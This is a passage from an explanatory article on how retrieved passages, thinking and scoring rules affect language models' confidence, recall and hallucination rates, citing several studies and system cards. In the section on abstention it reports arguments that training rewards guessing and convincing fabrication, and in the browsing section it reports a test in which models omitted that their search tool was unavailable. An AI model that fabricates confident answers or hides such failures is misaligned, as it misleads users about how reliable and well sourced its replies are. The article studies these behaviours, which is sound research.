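With invented values, the right-hand side might be 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68. A model that gives 0.75 when asked directly is inconsistent, with a gap of 0.34 on the log-odds scale that Potash uses. Claude Haiku 5.5's average gap was close to that, at 0.37. The most consistent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 0.08 and 0.12, which is less than two percentage points. Some of the gap came from the question's wording, but in four of the seven models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, part of it persisted across three wordings. Longer reasoning wasn't associated with better consistency.

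These gaps may understate the mismatch between answers with and without a passage. Potash asked for stated probabilities and kept the same records in every prompt, whereas adding a passage changes the prompt. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models to forecast events generated from stock returns, and measured incoherence by the profit a bettor could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Adding irrelevant details could increase this profit by an order of magnitude.

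Researchers have to test whether supplying the passage lowers average entropy. They should call the size of the drop mutual information only if they calculated the no-passage probabilities by averaging over passages, as Du and colleagues did.

### The early experiments

The first results came from models that are weak by today's standards. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues measured how a passage changed P(IK), a model's trained prediction of how likely it is to answer correctly. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", the P(IK) of a model with 52 billion parameters was 18%. Putting the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question raised it to 78%. The article's first sentence gives the founding date, so the model only had to match the year and copy the state's name.

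The result was interesting because P(IK) had been trained only on bare questions, so nothing in its training had rewarded a higher prediction when the prompt included an article.

P(IK) also rose on average across TriviaQA, a large set of quiz questions that come with Wikipedia articles, when the prompt included the article. It rose more with short articles than with long ones. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that the answer is easier to find in a short text, which is probably at least part of the reason. They also cut the longest articles off at 7,000 tokens, which may have removed some of the answers. Obscure subjects also tend to have short articles, and if P(IK) starts lower on those subjects, as it did for the rodeo question, it has more room to rise.

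The team also tested different hints for mathematics word problems. Showing more of a correct hint generally raised P(IK). Hints that led to a wrong answer also raised it, but by less than correct ones, and hints from other problems lowered it. So, at least for mathematics, P(IK) responded to more than the presence of extra text. These results show that the prediction moves in a sensible direction, but one example can't establish whether 78% was the right value for the rodeo question.

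In 2024, Kossen and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B TriviaQA questions with and without the accompanying passage. With the passage, accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, equivalent to going from about 6.3 equally likely answers to about 1.6.

They ran this comparison to test their semantic entropy probe, a classifier that uses a single hidden state to estimate whether the model's answers would vary. For each training question, they stored a hidden state from the greedy answer and labelled the semantic entropy of the ten sampled answers high or low, using the threshold that leaves the least variation within each group. They fitted a logistic regression to these hidden states and labels, which turns a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state into a probability that the entropy is high.

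After training, the probe needs no repeated samples. In the passage experiment, its input was the hidden state at the end of the model's answer. Most of its outputs were around 0.9 on questions without a passage. With the passage, the outputs were clearly lower, even though the probe's training data included no prompts with passages.

This experiment was designed to catch a probe that scores well by relying on the question alone, without detecting the model's uncertainty. Yes-or-no questions have few possible answers, so their entropy tends to be low. On a set of biomedical questions with many of that type, Kossen and colleagues suspect that recognising them was enough for a high score. Adding a passage lowers the entropy without changing the question, so the output of a probe that relied only on the question would have stayed near 0.9.

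A probe that gave lower values for any long prompt would also have passed this test, because adding a passage changes much more in the hidden state than uncertainty. Testing with an unrelated passage of the same length would have exposed such a probe. The probe's performance on question sets it hadn't trained on is some indirect evidence that it tracks uncertainty. For Llama-2-7B, its AUROC on these sets, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.077 higher than that of a probe trained directly on correctness. It still did less well than semantic entropy calculated from ten samples.

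### Confidence in answers that were already correct

Part of the fall in entropy comes from the model switching to a better answer. Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, removed that part by looking only at questions that a model answered correctly both with and without a relevant document. They tested three fairly recent open models on four question sets, drawing 200 questions from each. For every answer they calculated the length-normalised log-likelihood, then ran a paired t-test to see whether it was higher with the document. The t-statistic is the average change divided by its standard error, and with samples of this size a value above about 1.7 is significant at the 5% level:

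| Model | TriviaQA | StrategyQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.1 | 14.4 | −1.8 | −1.3 |
| Llama 4 17B | 5.4 | 8.4 | −2.8 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 9.5 | 12.2 | 1.0 | −0.7 |

Confidence rose for all three models on TriviaQA and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning. On Natural Questions, which consists of real Google queries, it didn't rise significantly for any of them. On PopQA, which asks about less common facts, it rose only for Llama 4. Yeh and Li say their test finds a rise most of the time, and it did in seven of the twelve comparisons. After a correction for running twelve tests, the PopQA result would no longer be significant, leaving six.

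The test was also one-sided, so it could detect only a rise. Llama 4's value of −2.8 on Natural Questions means its answers became less likely with a relevant document in the prompt. A two-sided test would have given a p-value below 0.01. With twelve comparisons, one such result might still be due to chance, but this result is a reason not to assume that a good passage always increases confidence.

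It is not clear why the question sets differ. One possible reason is that a yes-or-no answer can be worded in few ways, while a document about a person or a date may offer several ways to write the same answer, which can lower token likelihood. Measuring semantic entropy on the same questions would show whether the difference is real or comes from wording. The test also includes only questions the model can already answer without the passage, which limits how much more certain the passage can make it.

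The documents changed accuracy much more on questions that the models had failed without one. With a relevant document, the models correctly answered between 62% and 81% of these questions on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA. But with the document, Gemma correctly answered only 79.8% of the Natural Questions items it had answered correctly without it. If these rates hold for all 200 questions, Gemma gained about 52 correct answers and lost about 24, which raised its accuracy from 58.5% to roughly 72%.

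The document does not cause every loss. Yeh and Li counted a question as known if a model answered it correctly without a document, so lucky guesses counted as known. This matters most on StrategyQA, where random guessing would be right half the time. They also counted documents that supply only part of the evidence as "relevant", so some of the failures come from insufficient passages.

Yeh and Li also compared hidden states at the end of the prompt. Adding a relevant document left the final-layer state fairly close to its position without a document, while adding a document from another question usually moved it much further. They conclude that relevant documents mostly confirm what is already stored in the model's weights. That fits the questions the model could already answer, but it is less convincing for the rest, because a small movement was evidently enough to correct most of those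 answers outside StrategyQA. Their finding also suggests that an unrelated passage would be a demanding test for the entropy probe of Kossen and colleagues, since it would change the hidden state a lot without supplying any evidence.

### Passages that the model has already seen

A passage can help a model answer a question even if the model was trained on that passage. Gu and colleagues roughly doubled the nanochat models' accuracy on Google queries by giving them excerpts from their own training documents.

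In percentage points, the largest models gained more from the passage than the smallest. Their accuracy rose from about 28% to 52%, while that of the smallest models rose from about 1% to 2%. In relative terms, averaged over the versions of each size, accuracy rose by a factor of 2.4 for the smallest models and 1.9 for the largest, and Gu and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit more. But a model that gets only 2% of questions right when the passage contains the answer has hardly benefited, and mostly can't use the passage.

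The choice of passage also mattered. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, one of the largest models scored 22.8% closed-book, 58.7% with an excerpt from its training text and 77.9% with the original paragraph. Both passages contained the answer, but each question had been written for the original paragraph. A benchmark that always supplies that paragraph will therefore tend to show a larger benefit than a system would get from whatever text mentions the fact.

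Passages also made accuracy depend less on how often the answer appeared in the training data, especially on SQuAD. Gu and colleagues didn't measure uncertainty, so their results can't show whether the models became more confident. The models are small and only moderately accurate, so the figures may not apply to commercial systems.

### Evidence from larger and newer models

*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports a related result for much stronger models. It tested twenty, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Across all of them, accuracy was 77.9% overall and 12.0% when the search tool failed to supply sufficient text. Strong models evidently still depend on the passage for questions about specific financial documents. But the prompts for the questions where the search failed still contained some text, so the 12.0% doesn't measure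 closed-book accuracy. These questions may also have been harder than the rest.

Stated confidence needs careful interpretation, especially in newer models. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a model rated its confidence in a partly finished solution from 0 to 99. It nearly always chose 98 or 99, so the useful measure was how often it chose 99. It did so significantly more often in every altered context than in the baseline. If all these changes to the context can raise stated confidence, higher confidence with a passage doesn't prove that the model found its answer there.

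The drop in semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50 is probably a poor guide to how far it would fall for a current frontier model on the same questions. Llama-2-7B could answer only about a quarter of them from memory. A model that can answer most of them from memory starts with less entropy, so there is less room for it to fall. Large falls are more likely on material that the model couldn't have learned, such as a company's internal documents or last week's news. Anyone who needs a figure for a particular model will have to measure it on the kind of questions they plan to ask.

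### Which doubts a passage can settle

In the simplest case, the model lacks a fact because the event happened after training ended or the training text never mentioned it. The passage can then supply an answer that the weights can't. The passage can also supply a fact that was in the training text but that the model fails to recall, for reasons covered in the next section. The model may guess, give varying answers or abstain in either case, so its behavior doesn't show whether the fact was missing from training or just not recalled. The difference matters mainly to someone deciding how to fix the errors the model makes without the passage.

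A passage can also make a model settle on one reading of an ambiguous question. When asked the year of the Philadelphia Eagles' Super Bowl win, a model may alternate between 2017, the season, and 2018, the year the game was played. A passage that mentions only the date of the game will probably push all the samples to 2018, which removes the entropy even though the user may have meant the season. A clarifying question would establish which year the user wanted.

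Models sometimes remain uncertain because the passage covers only part of the problem. On the StrategyQA questions that the models had failed without a document, a relevant one led to a correct answer only 35% to 44% of the time, far less often than on the other three sets. Such a question may require two or three facts and an inference that joins them, so a document that supplies one fact leaves the other steps to the model. Even a passage with all the necessary information doesn't prevent every error, and the smallest nanochat models are an extreme example.

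Supplying a passage can also lower the model's entropy without showing that the passage is reliable. Checking its reliability requires other evidence, such as a second document or the model's parametric knowledge.

Finally, some questions have no settled answer. If historians disagree about the year of a battle, a passage that gives one year will make the model's answers more uniform, while a passage that fairly reports the dispute, and so better reflects what people know, may make them more varied.

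## Diagnosing plausible wrong answers given without the passage

Suppose a user asks a model, without a passage, which bassist helped found the Scottish band Love and Money, and the model replies "James Grant". Grant is a plausible guess because he was the band's singer and guitarist, but the bassist was Bobby Paterson. The model may never have learned Paterson's name, or it may have stored the name but failed to retrieve it. Neither possibility explains why the model guessed instead of saying that it didn't know.

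The reply looks the same whatever the cause, but the remedies differ. A fact that is missing from the weights has to come from more training or from a passage. A stored fact may come out if the model reasons first or if the user words the question differently. If the model was only guessing, its developer can train it to abstain more often. A researcher can look for the cause by asking again with one thing changed, while keeping the answer out of the prompt:

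| Change to the prompt or settings | What the new reply suggests |
|---|---|
| Add text from a likely training document, cut off just before the answer | If the reply is correct, the model has probably stored the fact |
| Turn on reasoning, or reword the question | If the reply is correct, the model probably had trouble recalling the fact |
| Say that wrong answers cost points and abstaining doesn't | If the model abstains, it was probably guessing |

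### Has the model stored the fact?

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, developed knowledge profiling, a method based on the cut-off text. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, wrote ten questions about each and put them to 13 models. Every model answered with and without thinking, that is, writing out intermediate reasoning before the answer. They sampled eight answers per question at a temperature of 1, which gave them about 4.5 million answers to grade.

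The commercial models' internals couldn't be inspected, so whether a model had stored a fact was inferred from its behaviour. For the Paterson fact, the model has to continue the opening of the band's Wikipedia article, which names Grant, the drummer and the keyboardist and breaks off after "along with bassist". Because a chat model might continue the sentence in some other reasonable way, a second prompt adds a question about the bassist to the same text. Thinking is off for both prompts so that the model can't work out an answer it hasn't stored.

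Four more questions test whether the model can recall the fact without the article. Two ask for the bassist, one in the article's wording and one in everyday language. The other two reverse the question by naming Paterson and asking for the band. The remaining questions are multiple-choice versions of these four.

The grade for a question is the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and incorrect answers together. A model counts as having stored a fact if its grade is above 0.5 on at least one of the two storage prompts. It counts as knowing the fact only if its grade is above 0.5 on all four open questions. The results for six of the models, as percentages of facts, were:

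| Model | Not stored | Stored, never recalled | Stored, recalled only with thinking | Stored, recalled directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 10.3 | 65.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The rows fall slightly short of 100 because the models sometimes knew a fact with thinking that they hadn't seemed to store.

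Gemini 3 Pro had stored 98% of the facts and GPT-5 had stored 95%. Without thinking, they failed to recall 26% and 34% of all the facts despite having stored them. With thinking, those shares fell to 11% and 12%. In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, an August 2026 summary for Google Research, Calderon and Yona (2026) conclude that errors in the leading models increasingly come from knowledge the models have but can't reliably recall. The Gemma family shows the same shift. From the smallest model to the largest, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% to 23%, while the share stored but never recalled rose from 13% to 32%.

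Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. But it directly recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored and only 63.3% of the rare ones. Researchers had usually attributed poor accuracy on rare facts to a lack of capacity, but these results point mainly to difficulty with recall, at least for large models and for facts that have a Wikipedia article.

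### What could be wrong with that inference

The definition of storage is easier to satisfy than the definition of knowledge, because storage requires success on only one of two prompts, while knowledge requires success on all four. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each of the six tests, independently of the others. It would appear to have stored 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but to know only 66% of them (0.9⁴), even though recall was no harder for it than completing the article. GPT-5's figures of 95% and 62% are not far from these.

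Real results on the same fact aren't independent, so the artificial gap should be smaller than in this example. As a rough check, the published figures show that GPT-5 failed to recall about 35% of its stored facts when it had to pass all four questions, but 17% when only the two in the article's direction counted. About half of its apparent recall failures therefore depend on requiring the reverse questions too, which don't matter to a user who wants the bassist's name. But 17% is still a lot for facts the model could complete in context, so the main finding holds in a weaker form.

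A strong model might also guess the missing word from the text before it. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts, and the smallest Gemma model passed the storage test only 14% of the time, so a weak model evidently can't guess most answers from the text. A stronger model can infer more from the same text. Researchers could measure this with articles about events after the model's training ended, because the model would have to infer any correct completion.

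Other choices matter less. The conclusions held when the team raised the passing grade from 0.5 to 0.99, and a second grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the first on 98.2% of a sample of answers. However, all the facts come from Wikipedia, which developers tend to include in training, so a figure of 95% is weak evidence about a company's internal documents or a specialist archive.

Knowledge profiling also doesn't measure whether a model should have abstained. The grade ignores abstentions, so a model that says "I don't know" seven times and gets the answer right once has a perfect grade. This rarely affected the results, partly because the prompts asked for only the answer, but it means the profiles can only distinguish missing facts from inaccessible ones.

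The storage test gives the model a relevant passage that lacks the answer, and the leading models often did better with that passage than with the question alone. So when a model answers correctly with a source passage, it may have copied the answer, or the surrounding text may have helped it recall the answer. A researcher can estimate the second effect by deleting the answer from the passage and asking again.

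### Getting a stored fact out

Thinking helped models trained to reason recover between 40% and 65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, and fewer than 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. Calderon and colleagues take this as evidence that thinking mainly helps a model find facts it has already stored, since none of the facts needs a chain of deductions. That interpretation is reasonable, but for the best models the comparison relies on few facts. There were only about 40 facts that Gemini 3 Pro hadn't stored, and it recovered roughly six of them.

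Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts by 20 percentage points and of popular ones by 11. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones. Models are known to struggle with reverse questions. A model trained on "A is B" often fails when asked what B is, a weakness called the reversal curse. But when Calderon and colleagues offered four possible answers, no model did notably worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, and nine of the 13 did better. The models must have stored something about the link in that direction, although picking from a list also lets a model rule out wrong options.

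Having a model recall relevant knowledge before it answers is a technique that predates today's reasoning models. In a 2022 experiment, a model first wrote a background text about the question, then answered with that text in its prompt. Its accuracy on TriviaQA rose from 55.3% to 68.6%. Since the prompt contained no outside information, the improvement had to come from better use of the knowledge already in the model's weights.

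Background text that the model writes itself isn't independent evidence, even though it looks like a source passage. If the model writes that Grant played bass, its answer will agree with the text, and ten samples based on the same text will probably agree with one another. Someone measuring uncertainty should therefore generate a new background text for each sample, because reusing one leaves out the model's uncertainty about what to write in it.

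The effect of thinking on that uncertainty depends on the model. In the models trained to reason, it made correct answers more consistent from sample to sample. In the Gemma models, which were only instructed to think step by step, more questions got at least one correct answer in eight samples, but fewer got a correct answer nearly every time. So the instruction made the Gemma answers more varied, and a rise in entropy after adding it wouldn't necessarily indicate less knowledge.

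### Which errors show up in repeated samples

Sampling the same question several times is the cheapest check on a closed-book answer. It catches confabulations but misses consistent errors. Here are four invented sets of ten answers to the question about the bassist, with the semantic entropy of each in nats:

| Set | Ten answers | Entropy | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Paterson 10 | 0 | Correct |
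| B | Grant 3, Cunningham 3, Paterson 2, Kerr 2 | 1.37 | Tie between two wrong names |
| C | Grant 9, Paterson 1 | 0.33 | Wrong |
| D | Grant 10 | 0 | Wrong |

Flagging answers with an entropy above 0.5 would catch only set B. Sets A and D have the same score, so no threshold can separate them. A majority vote doesn't help with D either, and in C it would discard the only correct answer.

Taking more samples helps detect errors that are nearly consistent. If a model gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.8, ten samples will all give that answer about 11% of the time. At 0.95, ten samples will all give it about 60% of the time, and thirty samples about 21% of the time. If the probability is 1, every sample will give the same wrong answer, so taking more will not reveal the error.

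The spread of the answers doesn't reveal the cause of an error. Scattered answers, for instance, don't necessarily mean that a fact is missing. A model that has never stored the bassist's name may answer Grant every time because it associates that name most strongly with the band. Calderon and colleagues give the opposite case as an illustration, in which a model that has stored where Oasis played their first show could still give the same wrong venue in eight samples out of eight, until thinking helps it find the right one. The two correct answers in set B also don't prove that the model knows anything about Paterson, since a random choice among four names would be right a quarter of the time.

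To find errors that a model makes consistently, a researcher has to change something other than the random seed. One option is to ask the reverse question. A model that names Grant as the bassist may still link Paterson to the right band, and the two answers would then conflict. Another model might give a different answer, although it could have learned the same misconception from similar training text. A source passage is the most direct check, if the passage is correct.

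### Why the model answers instead of abstaining

The best-known explanation is from Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI, who argued in 2025 that training and evaluation reward guessing. Their account of pretraining treats errors as a classification problem. If a network can't distinguish the true statement that Paterson played bass from the false one that Grant did, it will sometimes produce the false one. Even flawless training text wouldn't prevent this for facts that follow no pattern.

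The other part explains why later training doesn't remove these errors. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model is right with probability p, a guess earns p points on average and an abstention earns zero, so guessing is always at least as good. A model with a 30% chance on each of a hundred questions would average 30 points from guessing, along with 70 wrong answers. A developer who picks the highest-scoring version of a model will tend to pick one that guesses.

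With a penalty of k points for each wrong answer, the expected value of a guess becomes

p − k(1 − p)

which is positive only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). With a penalty of one point, guessing pays above 50% confidence. With three points it pays above 75%, and with nine points above 90%.

Kalai and colleagues want existing benchmarks to change their scoring. They doubt that adding new hallucination tests would be enough, since the established benchmarks dominate the leaderboards. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to training on human preferences, noting that people who rate answers often prefer confident, fluent ones. A reward model trained on their ratings can therefore score a convincing fabrication above an honest "I don't know". A model could learn to fabricate answers this way even if its developer ignored leaderboards.

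The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much of the behaviour it explains. Developers compete on much the same leaderboards, yet their models abstain at very different rates, so a developer can evidently train a model to be cautious despite the scoring.

A penalty also works only if the model can estimate, at least roughly, how likely it is to be right. In set B, its answers are spread over four names, which gives it a basis for abstaining. In set D, it acts as if p were close to 1, so it would keep answering "James Grant" under any of these penalties. Changing the scoring should therefore reduce confabulations more than consistent errors.

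A model that abstains may also withhold facts it has stored. GPT-5 could recall a fifth of the Wikipedia facts only with thinking. If it had learned to answer "I don't know" whenever direct recall failed, it would have made fewer errors but also left questions unanswered that it could have answered by thinking. A strict division between answering and abstaining also excludes replies such as "I think it was Grant, but I'm not sure", which may be the most useful kind.

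A researcher can test whether an incentive to guess explains a single wrong answer by stating a penalty for errors in the prompt. If the model abstains when told that a wrong answer loses nine points, it had some sign that its original answer was doubtful and guessed anyway. If it repeats "James Grant", the incentive to guess probably didn't cause the error.

### Closed-book error and abstention rates

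Several benchmarks now penalise wrong answers, including AA-Omniscience, which Jackson and colleagues designed. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with abstentions counting as zero. When the benchmark came out, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one. By the start of November 2026, the leading model had a net score of 54, although Artificial Analysis had by then removed the questions that had become too easy.

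We can work out from the published scores what each model did with the questions it couldn't answer. Claude Fable 5.1 was correct on 68% and had a net score of 46, so it must have been wrong on 22%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If c is its percentage of correct answers and w its percentage of wrong ones, then c − w = 54 and w = 0.11 × (100 − c), so c is about 59 and w is about 5.

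| AA-Omniscience v1.1, rounded | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or no answer | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

Fable answers more questions correctly, but it also gives more than four times as many wrong answers, so which model ranks first depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With no penalty, Fable leads by about nine points. It loses that lead once the penalty is a little more than half a point. The right penalty depends on how the answers will be used, and half a point may be fine for a pub quiz but much too low for questions about drug doses.

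Part of o3's 41-point lead over GPT-5 mini on the closed-book FACTS questions may also come from GPT-5 mini declining to answer when unsure, since a closely related mini model abstained on about half of the SimpleQA questions.

Developers publish further results in system cards, the safety and performance reports that accompany new models. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for hard factual questions answered without web search. The model was correct on 60.1% and unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. It therefore abstained on only about a third of the questions it didn't get right.

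According to Anthropic, the later Mythos 5.1 abstains less often on closed-book questions than Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more wrong answers, with a slightly lower net score. If the net score again subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, slightly fewer than half of the additional answers must have been correct, which is just below the rate at which answering instead of abstaining raises the score. Judged by accuracy alone, the change would have looked like an improvement.

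OpenAI's recent cards report errors on real conversations instead of quiz questions. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for its August releases, a grading model with web access checked replies to three sets of difficult prompts. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on each set. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna made over 60% fewer on medical, legal and financial prompts and about 30% fewer on the other two sets. These reductions are relative, and some may come from more cautious replies.

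One of the three sets consists of conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also uses such conversations, measuring whether the new model makes any error and whether it repeats the flagged one. Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures, especially at low reasoning settings. The repeat rate can reveal errors that persist from one model to the next, which sampling a single model would miss.

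Selecting conversations by their errors complicates the comparison. If a model answers "James Grant" 30% of the time and a user flags that answer, the same model will avoid the error in 70% of reruns without having improved. A fair test therefore has to rerun the old model too. Even then, the set will contain unusually many consistent errors from the models users complained about. OpenAI warns that error rates on these prompts are much higher than in ordinary use.

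Scores also depend on the reasoning effort setting. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's announcement of Astra reported the model's highest score across all effort levels. The Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told the magazine that the system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran the evaluations. Since thinking can recover a fifth of the facts in a test, the highest score may be well above what a user gets at the default setting.

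### Browsing compared with a supplied passage

Letting a model search the web usually lowers its error rate. In 2025, OpenAI tested seven models without browsing on three sets of questions that call for long factual answers, and their hallucination rates ranged from 0.8% to 37.7%. With browsing, the rates for five of these models ranged from 0.6% to 5.7%. The two models tested only without browsing could account for part of the difference, but not all of it, because seven of the rates without browsing were above 5.7% and two models on three question sets produce only six rates.

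The lowest rates hardly changed, so models that made many errors from memory benefited most. The later *GPT‑5.2* (2025), a blog post citing OpenAI's documentation via Mashable, gives average hallucination rates of 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5.2's rate also fell with browsing.

These figures don't measure the effect of supplying the right passage, because a model with a search tool has to decide to use it, write a query, choose a page and find the answer there. Suppose it searches on 90% of questions, finds a page with the answer in 80% of those searches, and reads the page correctly 95% of the time. It then gets 68% of the questions right from a page (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95), compared with 95% if it were given the page every time. On the 28% of questions where it never sees such a page, it has to rely on its memory or on whatever else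 it found.

Comparing a model's answers with browsing on and off doesn't separate the quality of the search from the model's ability to read. To separate them, a researcher needs a third run with the correct passage in the prompt. It also helps to record, for each question in the browsing run, whether the model searched and whether any page it opened contained the answer. Errors on questions where the model didn't search are closed-book errors, so the tests for storage and recall apply to them.

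Search can also fail without the user noticing. In one test in the Astra card, OpenAI gives a model a task that would normally require a search while the search tool is unavailable, and counts how often the final message doesn't mention that the tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol left this out ten times as often as Astra. A user who had turned browsing on could easily assume the model had looked up the answer, so the search log is more reliable than the browsing setting for checking whether a search took place.

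## What happens when the passage is incomplete or unrelated

A search can return a passage that is on the right subject but doesn't answer the question. The model may then answer from memory, guess from what the passage contains, or abstain. In some experiments, models abstained less often when given passages, even poor ones. In others, unhelpful passages led models to abstain on questions they could have answered from memory.

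### What makes a passage sufficient

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a passage sufficient if some plausible answer to the question follows from it, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question about which famous laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. The sufficient passage says that the room was at CERN. The insufficient passage is also about 404 errors, but it doesn't name a laboratory. It explains that the error means the server can't find a page, perhaps because of a typing mistake in the address.

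A rater needs only the question and the passage to apply the definition, because a passage is sufficient if it supports any plausible answer, correct or not. A plausible answer only has to be the right kind of thing, such as a place when the question is about a birthplace. The label can therefore be used in a working system, where nobody knows the correct answer in advance. A sufficient passage can also be false. The moon sentence would still be sufficient if the year were misprinted as 1973, and the passage about CERN is sufficient even though the story of Room 404 is probably an urban legend.

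A passage can be sufficient even if the answer takes several steps to work out, as long as it contains the facts needed for each step. "Bob's mother was born in New York" doesn't establish where Bob was born, but it would if the passage added that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. The passage also has to resolve any ambiguity. "Bob lives in Paris" is insufficient for a question about which country he lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas, but a mention of his train journey from Paris to Marseille would make it sufficient.

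Labeling a passage only as sufficient or insufficient is crude, as *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) implies by studying questions that a passage only partly answers. If a user asks for the date of the last moonwalk and the names of the crew, a passage that gives only the date is insufficient, but the model should still give the date.

Joren and colleagues used a language model to label passages in bulk. They first labelled 115 deliberately difficult examples by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched 93% of these labels. Checking whether the passage contains the reference answer matched 81%, but requires knowing that answer in advance. With so few examples, the model's true accuracy on similar material could be between about 87% and 96%.

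### Wrong with enough information, right without it

Joren and colleagues then tested models from 2024 on three question sets. FreshQA has questions whose answers change over time, with web pages chosen by hand as sources. Musique and HotpotQA contain many questions that require combining several facts. The rater judged 77% of the FreshQA passages sufficient, but only 45% of those for Musique. These are the percentages of correct answers, graded by a language model:

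| Model | FreshQA: sufficient | FreshQA: insufficient | Musique: sufficient | Musique: insufficient | HotpotQA: sufficient | HotpotQA: insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1 | 41.2 | 83.4 | 49.5 | 67.5 | 49.4 |
| GPT-4o | 89.1 | 44.1 | 83.4 | 61.4 | 71.9 | 59.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1 | 33.3 | 74.0 | 40.4 | 66.7 | 38.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5 | 6.9 | 23.3 | 10.1 | 64.1 | 37.9 |

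Even with sufficient passages, the three large models answered wrongly or abstained on between 11% and 33% of the questions. On the 63 hand-labelled examples with sufficient passages, Gemini gave a wrong answer to 14%, GPT-4o to 13% and Claude to 3%, while Claude abstained on another 11%. Some answers were counted as wrong because the reference answer contradicted the source. In other cases, the model had all the facts but combined them incorrectly.

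Joren and colleagues found that leading models answered a surprising 35–62% of questions correctly when the passage was insufficient. They think most of these correct answers came from what the models already knew. But many remained after they removed the questions that a model could answer without a passage, so there must be other reasons too.

A model can still answer correctly by luck when the passage is incomplete or unrelated. Guessing gives it an even chance on a yes-or-no question, or on one that asks which of two bands has more members. A partial passage can also supply a fact the model hasn't memorized. For example, one question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in a television series. The passage lists the film's actresses but not their television roles, so a model that has memorized the roles can combine them with the list to find the answer. Models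 can also guess the intended meaning of an ambiguous question.

The rater's mistakes account for some of the rest. Its precision and recall were both 93.5% on the hand-labelled examples. If the same rates held for FreshQA and Musique, about 22% of the passages labelled insufficient in FreshQA would really be sufficient, compared with about 5% in Musique.

The hand-labelled examples give a much lower estimate of how often models answer correctly without enough information. On the 52 examples with insufficient passages, the four models in the table answered only 10% to 23% correctly and abstained on 50% to 62%. Those questions were chosen to depend on their passages, so they were probably harder to answer from memory. A figure like 35–62% therefore depends on the questions as much as on the models, and wouldn't carry over to a company's internal documents.

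### Did passages make models abstain less?

Joren and colleagues report that adding passages reduced abstention rates from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. They call this a paradox, since a model should still abstain when the passage is insufficient.

The paper's text doesn't name the question set behind these numbers, but a figure caption links Gemini's 100% to FreshQA. Declining to answer is reasonable for a model without access to current information when the answers keep changing. Since 77% of the FreshQA passages were sufficient, most of those abstentions should disappear when the model is given the passages.

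Claude's 52% abstention rate is hard to reconcile with the accuracy table, which implies that Claude correctly answered about 64% of FreshQA, 55% of Musique and 51% of HotpotQA when given passages. If both results come from the same runs, it can't also have abstained on 52% of any of these sets. Both could be correct if the lower abstention rates covered only questions with insufficient passages, but then the rates with and without passages would be for different questions.

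When passages were supplied, the large models' prompt included an instruction to answer "using only the provided search results" and didn't mention abstaining. The paper doesn't report a closed-book prompt for these models, so readers also can't tell how much of the change came from the prompt's wording.

For two smaller models, the paper does give both prompts, and both tell the model to say "I don't know" if it is uncertain. Here are the results without and with passages, as percentages of questions:

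| Model and question set | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
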